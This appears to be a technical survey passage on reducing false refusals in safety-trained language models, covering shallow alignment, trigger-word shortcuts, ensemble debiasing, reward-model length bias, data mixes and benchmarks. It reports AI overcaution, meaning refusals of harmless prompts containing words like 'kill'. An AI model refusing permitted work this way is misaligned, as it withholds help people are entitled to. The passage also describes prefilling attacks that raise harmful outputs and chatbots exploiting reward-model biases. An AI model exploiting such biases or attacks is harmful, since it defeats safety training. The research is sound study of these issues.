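In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. They measured KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at each token of a harmful answer. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

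Beginning a response with a refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to help, and a base model has already learned this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing little more than the opening of its responses.

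Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the response and 0.5 later on. They attribute this difference to the training signal, which they argue is stronger for early tokens because all later tokens depend on them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of harm shows most clearly at the fixed tokens that introduce the chatbot's turn, rather than in the words of its response.

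Refusing is therefore closer to a single yes-or-no label than the length of a response suggests, which favors an ensemble that acts only on the decision to refuse or comply.

### An ensemble on the decision alone

The simplest version uses a marker like the one in *Refusal Tokens*, which the model writes before each response to show whether it will refuse. Let $d$ be the right marker for prompt $x$, $p_\theta$ the main model's probabilities for the two markers, and $b$ the shortcut-only model's. The loss is

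$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{p_\theta(d \mid x)\, b(d \mid x)}{\sum_{d'} p_\theta(d' \mid x)\, b(d' \mid x)} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}).$$

The first term is the bias product of Clark and colleagues for a classifier with two labels, so the earlier calculations for the toy dataset apply unchanged. The second term is ordinary SFT on the response. The response comes after the marker, which already indicates whether to write a refusal or an answer, so the trigger word adds little information.

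*Refusal Tokens* tested the marker without an ensemble on Llama 3 8B. The training data included harmless prompts that resemble ones the model should refuse, about one for every ten refusals. With these prompts included, training with the marker gave a better trade-off between correct and false refusals than training without it. *Refusal Tokens* cautions that the marker does not guarantee a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision token before replying, provides some evidence that such a token does affect the reply. Overwriting the token made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change.

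Without a marker, the developer has to identify a refusal from its wording. The first token is not enough, because "I" begins both "I cannot help with that" and "I would start by closing the program". The developer could instead add up the probabilities of a list of refusal openings and use the total as $p_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x)$. The list must cover the refusals in the training data, and each opening adds computation.

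The ensemble is harder to apply to reasoning models. If a model writes an assessment before its decision token, the token may only record a conclusion already reached in the assessment. Applying the ensemble to the token would then leave any shortcut in the assessment in place.

### An ensemble on every token

A developer could instead train a small language model that sees only the shortcut $x^b$ and the response so far, and combine it with the main model at each token $v$:

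$$\hat P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(\log P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \log P_b(v \mid x^b, y_{<t})\big).$$

The loss is the usual sum of $-\log \hat P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the response, and $\alpha$ sets how much the small model contributes to $\hat P$.

*N-gram Is Back* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to improve text generation, not to remove a shortcut. The small model was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. On a Wikipedia dataset, adding it to GPT-2 in both training and inference lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 22.2 to 21.3. The 5-gram model alone scored 116.4.

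Li and colleagues kept the 5-gram model when they used the system, and the mathematics shows why. If $P^*$ is the true distribution of the next token, the main model minimizes the loss at

$$P_\theta \;\propto\; \frac{P^*}{P_b^{\,\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and the small model predicts the next token perfectly, the right-hand side is the same for every token. The ideal main model would then give every token in its vocabulary equal probability, and would write nonsense when used without the small model. A pretrained model would not get that far in a short training run, but the loss would push it in that direction on common phrases.

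Reducing $\alpha$ to zero during training solves this problem. In a translation experiment, Li and colleagues dropped the 5-gram model after 10,000 steps. The average translation score was 33.97, compared with 33.79 when they kept the 5-gram model throughout and 33.32 when they never used it. But a debiasing run that reduces $\alpha$ to zero finishes with ordinary training, in which learning the trigger lowers the loss again.

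A better repair is to restore the division by label frequency that Clark and colleagues left out of the bias product. Tokens are not equally common, so here the term has to stay:

$$\hat P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{P_b(v \mid x^b, y_{<t})}{P_b(v \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction compares the small model's prediction with and without the trigger. Where the trigger makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and the token trains the main model as usual. In the toy dataset, half of all responses are refusals, but 97.8% are when the trigger is present, so the fraction is 1.96 for the opening of a refusal and 0.04 for the opening of an answer. Their ratio is about 45 to 1, the same as in the decision ensemble. After the opening, the fraction would usually be close to 1. The developer would therefore get the effect of a decision ensemble without needing a marker or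 a list of openings.

Answers to prompts containing "kill" often repeat the word, as in "to kill the process, type". The small model would learn this too, so as a side effect the main model would still have less reason to learn to reuse the user's words.

The same fraction could also be used to correct a finished model by subtracting one model's scores from another's during text generation, which is the idea behind contrastive decoding.

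### An ensemble in the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores whole responses, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model $r$ learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Multiplying two such probabilities and renormalizing is the same as adding the differences in reward. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the product-of-experts loss is

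$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \big[r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big] + \big[r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\big] \Big).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the main reward model and $r_\psi$ is a shortcut reward. After this stage, the developer discards $r_\psi$ and trains the chatbot with $r_\phi$ alone.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used this approach against length bias, the tendency of reward models to score longer responses higher whatever their content. Their main reward models had 7 billion parameters, while the shortcut model had 560 million and trained at a higher learning rate. They also added random noise to the shortcut model's input to scramble the text's meaning without changing its length. Both models trained together on pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and a related one. The published formula takes the logarithm of each reward, which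 is undefined for the negative rewards the paper reports, so the implementation probably resembles the sum above.

The table shows the average response length after reinforcement learning starting from Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. The paper gives no unit, but it is probably characters, since the models could write at most 512 tokens.

| Test prompts | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts | Shortcut model only |
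|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 513 | 689 | 586 | 684 |
| Related dataset | 532 | 721 | 617 | 713 |

The product of experts cut the growth in length by more than half. In a limited sample of comparisons, human judges preferred its responses to those obtained with the ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The rank correlation between length and reward also fell, from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA.

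It is unclear whether the shortcut model learned only length. In tests with BLOOMZ, it picked the preferred response 66.6% to 66.7% of the time, compared with 67.1% to 67.5% for the main model. The gap stayed below one percentage point when Shen and colleagues varied model size. Either length explains nearly everything these reward models had learned, or the noise left much of the meaning intact and the shortcut model learned real preferences. In the second case, the ensemble also pushed the main model away from those preferences.

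Applying this to refusals requires a different shortcut reward. Length is a property of the response, but a trigger is in the prompt, which both responses in a pair share. A reward that depended only on the trigger would add the same number to both and have no effect on their difference. The shortcut reward therefore has to depend on both the trigger and whether the response refuses. With the proportions of the toy dataset, it would score refusals $\log 45 \approx 3.8$ points above answers when the trigger is present.

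Reinforcement learning then magnifies any remaining difference between the main rewards for refusing and answering. Shen and colleagues subtract a penalty, with coefficient $\beta = 0.05$, for moving away from the starting model. The model that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies the starting model's odds of refusing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. A $\Delta$ of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a $\Delta$ of −0.2 divides them by the same factor. A debiased reward model therefore needs only a small preference for refusing harmful requests, but a slight error in the other direction would train the chatbot to comply.

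### Later work on reward models

Since 2023, researchers have targeted other cues and moved away from shortcut models. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) criticizes the product of experts and ODIN, a method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, because each handles only one bias specified in advance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for counterfactual invariance, meaning the reward should stay the same if only the irrelevant cue changes. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) addresses flattery by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset and training the reward model to disregard it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a trained reward model for cues such as length, exclamation marks and bold text.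 The work continued into September 2026 with *BiasReducer* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

These cues are mostly features of the response, so the methods would need the same adaptation as the length ensemble before they could address triggers. They may also run into a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes. When a reward model relies on several related cues, removing one can shift the chatbot toward exploiting the others. For example, a reward model that no longer reacts to "kill" might still favor refusing anything that mentions weapons.

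### Reinforcement learning has no label to correct

SFT compares the ensemble's prediction with the correct label. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own response and receives a reward, so there is no target token whose loss the shortcut-only model could reduce. Using the shortcut still earns reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found in controlled experiments that models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to use the features that are easiest to extract.

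Suppose the reward is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, and a model that sees only the trigger refuses with probability $p$ when it is present. Its total expected reward on the 460 toy prompts with a trigger is $450p + 10(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1$. SFT would settle at 97.8%. The push toward refusing, measured on the model's log-odds, is

$$(450 - 10)\, p\,(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At $p = 0.999$, the model answers a harmless prompt with a trigger about once in a thousand tries, so it almost never receives the reward for answering. Under SFT, the written answers to those ten prompts would still push the model toward answering with nearly full force. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps $p$ below 1. The experiments with *DeShortcut-Align* show no consistent difference, since ordinary reinforcement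 learning produced more false refusals than SFT on one model and fewer on two others.

A developer can replace the ensemble with weights on the prompts:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i, y)\big], \qquad w_i = 1 - b(d_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot, $d_i$ is the right decision for prompt $x_i$ and $b$ is the shortcut-only model. Drawing prompts in proportion to $w_i$ has the same effect. As in supervised training, this rule gives the harmful and harmless toy prompts with a trigger equal total weight, so the push toward refusing is zero at any $p$. The weights have to be in place from the start, because a larger weight on a prompt that the model hardly ever answers changes almost nothing. They also cannot repair a reward model that itself prefers refusals whenever it sees a trigger.

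### Removing the stock refusal sentence

The form of the target response also affects how easily a model learns the shortcut. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The study fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, changing only the form of the refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered. The first two test sets contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and the last two contain harmful prompts.

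| Model | Refusals in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statement and rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | statement and rationale | 49 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | rationale only | 75 | 77 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | statement and rationale | 44 | 51 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | rationale only | 68 | 69 | 0 | 3 |
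| Qwen2.5-7B | statement and rationale | 37 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rationale only | 65 | 76 | 3 | 3 |

Dropping the statement raised the models' answer rate on XSTest's safe prompts by 24 to 32 percentage points. Llama answered 39% of these prompts when the statement came first in the training refusals and 60% when it came last. Cutting the rationale to one sentence, about as long as a stock statement, preserved most of the benefit, so length does not explain the effect. Rationales that named the requested action did even better, with Llama answering 80% of the prompts, compared with 66% for rationales that mentioned only "this kind of behavior".

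These results fit the shortcut explanation. A stock statement is the same for every harmful prompt, so a trigger word is enough to predict its first tokens. A rationale about counterfeiting differs from one about burglary, so a model has to use more of the prompt to predict it. Kim and Kim also removed words from prompts one at a time and checked by hand which removals affected Llama most. After training with the statement, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts. After training on rationales alone, it was never a risky-sounding word and nearly always one that carried the meaning of the request.

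In a more direct test, they added the statement only to refusals of prompts with one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%. For "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a drop of three prompts out of 50. The result for "money" is less clear, because the model also answered fewer harmless "money" prompts when a different keyword was chosen.

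As a control, Kim and Kim placed "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, and Llama's score on safe XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a refusal statement. The phrase does not refuse anything, but it gives the safety responses a fixed opening that trigger words can predict. A refusal marker is also a fixed opening, so a developer who adds one probably also needs the ensemble or the weights.

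The loss of safety is small but uncertain. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% on Llama and from 0% to 6% on Mistral. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, compliance was at most 2% on all four models. The main judge, a Llama model, agreed only moderately with people about harmful compliance (kappa 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On four tests with disguised or adversarial prompts, the two kinds of training differed by about one point on average. All of these tests used each model's single most likely response, so they do not show how often sampling would produce a harmful one.

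### Under-refusal when the main model works alone

The main model works alone after training, but the ensemble gave it little training in refusing harmful prompts that contain a trigger. The same weakness lowered the bias product's accuracy on the entailed pairs in HANS.

Suppose a chatbot samples its responses, and training stops when the loss on harmful toy prompts with a trigger is 0.001. After ordinary training, the model would comply with these prompts about 0.1% of the time. The ensemble's odds of refusing them are 45 times the main model's. At the same loss, the ensemble's odds are about 1,000 to 1, so the main model's are only about 22 to 1. On its own, the main model would comply about 4.3% of the time, and someone who asked ten times would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer.

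Shallow safety alignment makes such failures worse, because little stops a response once it has started badly. When Qi and colleagues forced safety-trained models to begin their responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

Reward models show the same kind of damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues that tried to remove length bias either by balancing the data or by separating length from quality. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Those prompts correspond to harmful requests with a trigger, because in both cases the cue points to the right answer.

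A developer could use a smaller $\alpha$ to keep some of the shortcut, but some false refusals would remain. Putting the shortcut-only model back after training would restore the refusals but also the original errors, as Utama and colleagues found on HANS. At a minimum, the developer should test the main model alone on harmful prompts that contain triggers and sample many responses to each.

Training could also help a model recover from a bad start to a response. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which made models more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average. However, a model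 that can refuse at any point in a response can also do so falsely, so the developer would have to measure false refusals again after this training.

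## Borderline prompts in safety training data as a form of reweighting

Developers who want fewer false refusals usually add borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data and leave the loss function unchanged. The effect is similar to example reweighting, a debiasing method, because a group's share of the training examples determines its weight in the average loss.

### Copies and weights

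Repeating an example $n$ times adds its loss to the total $n$ times, which is the same as giving it a weight of $n$. The two versions differ only in how smoothly training goes, since copies spread an example's influence over many steps and a large weight delivers it in one. Sorting the $N$ examples into groups gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, L_g(\theta),$$

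where $N_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is their average loss. A mix of harmful, plainly harmless and borderline prompts is therefore a set of group weights $N_g/N$. Unlike the weights in group DRO, they stay fixed during training.

The toy dataset needs two additions to remove the shortcut.

| Group | Original prompts | Added prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 450 | 0 | 450 |
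| Harmless, with trigger | 10 | 440 | 450 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 50 | 440 | 490 |
| Harmless, without trigger | 490 | 0 | 490 |

The trigger rule is now right on 940 of 1,880 prompts, no better than guessing. Adding only the 440 harmless prompts, as in the toxicity recipe, would leave the trigger useful for predicting the label. It would also cut the share of refusals from 50% to 35%, which could make the model less cautious in general.

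A developer could reach the same balance without writing new prompts by counting each of the ten harmless prompts with a trigger 45 times and each of the 50 harmful prompts without one 9.8 times. Weights from a shortcut-only model produce the same balance within each half of the data. But the 460 original prompts with a trigger would then have an effective sample size of about 39, compared with 900 for the enlarged set. If harmless uses of trigger words fell into 100 equally common kinds, ten random prompts would cover about ten of them and 450 would cover about 99.

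The 450 different prompts are also harder to memorize than ten repeated ones, and a labeling error among the 440 does less damage because it counts once instead of 45 times.

### What early mixes did

For *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. As they added safety data, safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model falsely refused more prompts. This happened both on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as "give me a recipe for Christmas Crack" (a kind of toffee). With all the safety data, the model falsely refused about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts and a much higher share of the borderline ones, and words such as "bomb" caused some of the errors. Helpfulness examples outnumbered safety examples by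 nine to one, but most of them were presumably harmless prompts without a trigger, which the model already handled well.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) also found that safety training can make a model too cautious, but with far less data. They added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, most paired with refusals, to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For LLaMA 7B, 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2% to 5% of the mix) were enough to make responses substantially less harmful without lowering scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000 (9%), the model was too cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

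They also found that the form of the prompts matters. Models trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A training mix can therefore cover the right topics and still miss a group of prompts that differs only in phrasing.

A year later, Meta was treating borderline prompts as a separate category of training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added them to the SFT data and the DPO preference pairs, and ran experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpful examples. Adversarial prompts try to elicit a harmful answer, often in disguise, so some of them correspond to the toy dataset's harmful prompts without a trigger. Meta used a higher share of borderline examples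 in the more difficult risk areas. It also prepared different mixes for different model sizes, because smaller models needed more safety data relative to helpfulness data and were worse at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

For languages other than English, Meta added adversarial and borderline examples in rounds while tracking the rates of unsafe responses and false refusals. Like group DRO, this raises the weight of whichever group is doing badly, but it is slower because people make the changes by hand between training runs, based on a few average rates. Those rates come from Meta's internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

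Even when a model's training data has a good mix of prompts, a separate guard model can add false refusals. Meta tested its guard, Llama Guard 3, on English prompts to the largest Llama 3 model. Screening prompts reduced unsafe responses by 76% but increased false refusals by 95%, while screening responses reduced unsafe responses by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. One likely reason is that a question about killing weeds may look dangerous even though the answer is clearly harmless.

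### FalseReject

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a group of borderline prompts that other developers can add to their own data. It has about 15,000 training prompts with answers and 1,100 test prompts, across 44 categories of harm. To vary the prompts, the researchers used a language model to extract people, places, objects and concepts, and the relations between them, from toxic prompts in existing datasets.

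A second model used these elements to write a prompt that looked harmful but wasn't. Another model judged whether the prompt was harmless, and several others responded to it. The pipeline kept the prompt only if at least one of them refused and a final model confirmed that the request was harmless. Otherwise, the second model used the feedback to try again. Like Just Train Twice, this procedure selects examples that some model gets wrong, but it generates new ones instead of repeating a fixed set.

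The researchers then trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject, a ratio of roughly nine to one taken from earlier work. The general examples came from either Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, or OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning examples. The figures below are the percentages of harmless prompts that received useful responses and of harmful prompts that received safe ones.

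| Model and general data | FalseReject examples | OR-Bench, hard (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu 3 | no | 53.3 | 65.5 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu 3 | yes | 77.5 | 99.2 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | no | 44.6 | 57.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | yes | 64.7 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 100 |
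| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | no | 98.3 | 97.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | yes | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 |

With Tulu 3, Llama gained 41 points on the FalseReject test and 20 on OR-Bench, while Qwen gained 34 and 24. Both tests use harmless prompts that look harmful, but the FalseReject test comes from the same pipeline as the training prompts. The models probably learned patterns specific to that pipeline's prompts as well as the general distinction between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful. Even with the added data, Llama failed to respond usefully to about a third of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

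In the OpenThoughts rows, adding harmless prompts raised safe responses to AdvBench from 17.1% to 100%. Group weights alone don't explain this, since more harmless prompts should make a model more willing to answer. The model probably also learned when to withhold help, because each written answer describes a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, helps with the safe one and explains the concern about the other.

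The scoring also favors such answers. Partial help that avoids harmful content counts as a success on harmless and harmful prompts, so a model could score 100% on both by giving every sensitive request a careful, partial answer.

### When the written answers matter more than the mix

Other work suggests that target responses can matter as much as proportions. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on safety data and varied the share of examples that included a reflection on whether the request was safe. Raising that share from 0 to 1 steadily reduced false refusals on XSTest, while safety and general knowledge stayed about the same.

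López-Ávila and colleagues instead changed the answers to harmless prompts, replacing those from outside sources with checked answers closer to the model's own style. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one way of building the dataset and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another.

They also found that the training mix can differ from what the developer intended. When the model wrote its own refusals for training, the standard procedure of one attempt per prompt silently dropped 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the pool. These were the difficult prompts, and dropping them gave them a weight of zero. The revised procedures left only 79 failures.

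### Safe completions

Adding borderline prompts works best when each request has one right decision, but that isn't true of every request. A question about biology or computer security may deserve a general answer but not detailed instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used in GPT-5 to handle such cases.

In their opening example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, received two requests for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutrally phrased request in full and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". Refusal training teaches a model to decide based on what the prompt suggests about the user's intent, so a change of phrasing can reverse the decision even when the answer would be identical.

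Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response $i$ earns

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ is its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Harmful instructions have $s_i = 0$ and earn nothing, however helpful they are. An informative refusal can earn a moderate reward, since $h_i$ also counts useful alternatives and a clear explanation.

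Suppose a model can respond to a harmless question about killing a Python process with a bare apology ($h = 0.1$), a refusal with some general advice ($h = 0.4$), or a full answer ($h = 0.9$). All three are safe, so their rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. A model that nearly always refuses would rarely receive a reward given only for full answers. Graded rewards also favor a refusal with advice over a bare apology, which may make a learned false refusal easier to undo.

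To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was substantially more helpful, safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest.

The method still depends on the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning. If few of these are harmless prompts with a trigger, the model has few chances to learn that a full answer gets a higher reward on them. The models that score helpfulness and safety could also have learned to rely on the trigger. Still, the direction seems to have lasted, since *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

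### Harmless rewrites of harmful training prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, from March 2026, is the most direct test of matched borderline data. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts into harmless ones that keep most of their content. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer a rewrite, they tried again. They call what remains after removing the harmful intent a refusal trigger. The term covers whole events and stock phrases such as "Can you help me", not just single words like "kill".

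Their training loss shows the weighting openly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, each harmless example counts four times as much as each harmful one, just as if it appeared four times.

The first experiment tested whether refusals spread to the rewrites. Before SFT, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refuses very little, refused 3.6% of the rewrites. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71.4% of them but only 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. This supports the idea that refusals spread to prompts that resemble the training data, although the model may also have refused the looser paraphrases less often because they sound more innocent.

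They then compared two sources of harmless training data, 248 of their own prompts and about 22,000 general Alpaca examples. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of harmless prompts that the models refused. Koala contains everyday requests and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that got a response other than a refusal.

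| Model and harmless data | OR-Bench, hard | JailbreakBench, harmless | Koala | GSM8K | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no safety training | 16.8 | 10 | 5.0 | 0 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 99.9 | 96 | 57.2 | 95.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3, matched prompts | 59.2 | 56 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, no safety training | 10.4 | 6 | 3.3 | 0 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 99.6 | 90 | 43.3 | 30.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
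| Qwen2.5, matched prompts | 51.6 | 75 | 15.0 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

On Llama 3, the matched prompts cut refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts from 99.9% to 59.2%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The researchers write that their method brings refusals below the level of the untuned model, but in their own results, across both models and all five tests of harmless prompts, refusals were above that level in nine of ten cases and equal to it in the tenth.

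Training Llama 3 with reinforcement learning produced the same general pattern but a larger drop in safety. Refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98.5% to 57.1%, and attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

The Alpaca results are surprisingly bad. The model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems just after training on 22,000 helpful answers, while Bianchi and colleagues' models still answered general instructions after training on a similar amount of Alpaca data with up to 2,000 safety examples. The generic data may have had much less weight in training than its size suggests. If the code averages the loss over each dataset instead of summing it as in the formula, a dataset of 22,000 examples has no more weight than one of 248. The comparison would then exaggerate the advantage of the matched prompts over ordinary practice.

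The researchers also detected refusals by searching for keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses refusals worded differently and counts an evasive but harmless reply to a harmful prompt as a successful attack. Safety training teaches a model stock phrases that the keywords catch, so some of the increase in detected refusals over the untuned models may come from how the models word refusals rather than how often they refuse.

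The best evidence for matching comes from a smaller experiment that used looser paraphrases as the harmless training data. When the paraphrases dropped one detail of the original prompt, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, about the same as with Alpaca, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The harmless prompts therefore had to stay close to the harmful ones to keep refusals low, but this also made the model less safe. DeShortcut-Align, which builds harmless prompts around the words that most affect a refusal, showed a similar trade-off.

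### Where a fixed mix falls short

A developer has to set the weights of a data mix by hand. With three kinds of data there are two ratios to choose, and trying every combination of five values for each takes 25 training runs. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that the best values for one model size may not suit another. Group DRO also has settings to tune, but it finds the group weights within a single run.

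A fixed mix also does not increase the weight of a group that remains difficult. Suppose a model trained on the enlarged toy dataset falsely refuses 60% of the 45 harmless prompts about drugs and 2% of the other 405 harmless prompts with a trigger. The overall false refusal rate on these prompts is 7.8%, which may look acceptable, and a developer who sees only that rate has no reason to write more drug prompts. Group DRO would upweight the drug prompts only if they had their own group, so it also depends on someone noticing the category.

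Adding data can supply variety that group DRO cannot, but that variety depends on who writes the prompts and how they are filtered. Requiring GPT-4o to answer every rewrite discards any harmless prompt that GPT-4o itself falsely refuses, so the model in training never sees those cases, which may be the ones it needs most. FalseReject instead keeps only prompts that at least one model refuses, but some of those refusals may be correct, and the models that judge the prompts may not notice.

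## Group-robust preference optimization over harmful and benign prompts

Group DRO could replace the hand-set weights of a data mix, but SFT losses on refusals and answers are hard to compare. Group-robust preference optimization applies group DRO to pairs of responses instead of single target responses.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on prompts that each come with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT, and a frozen copy of it stays available for comparison. The margin of a pair is

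$$h_\pi(x, y_w, y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, h_\pi(x, y_w, y_l))\big].$$

The margin measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry model as reward models, with $\beta h_\pi$ in place of the difference in rewards, so it needs no separate reward model. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

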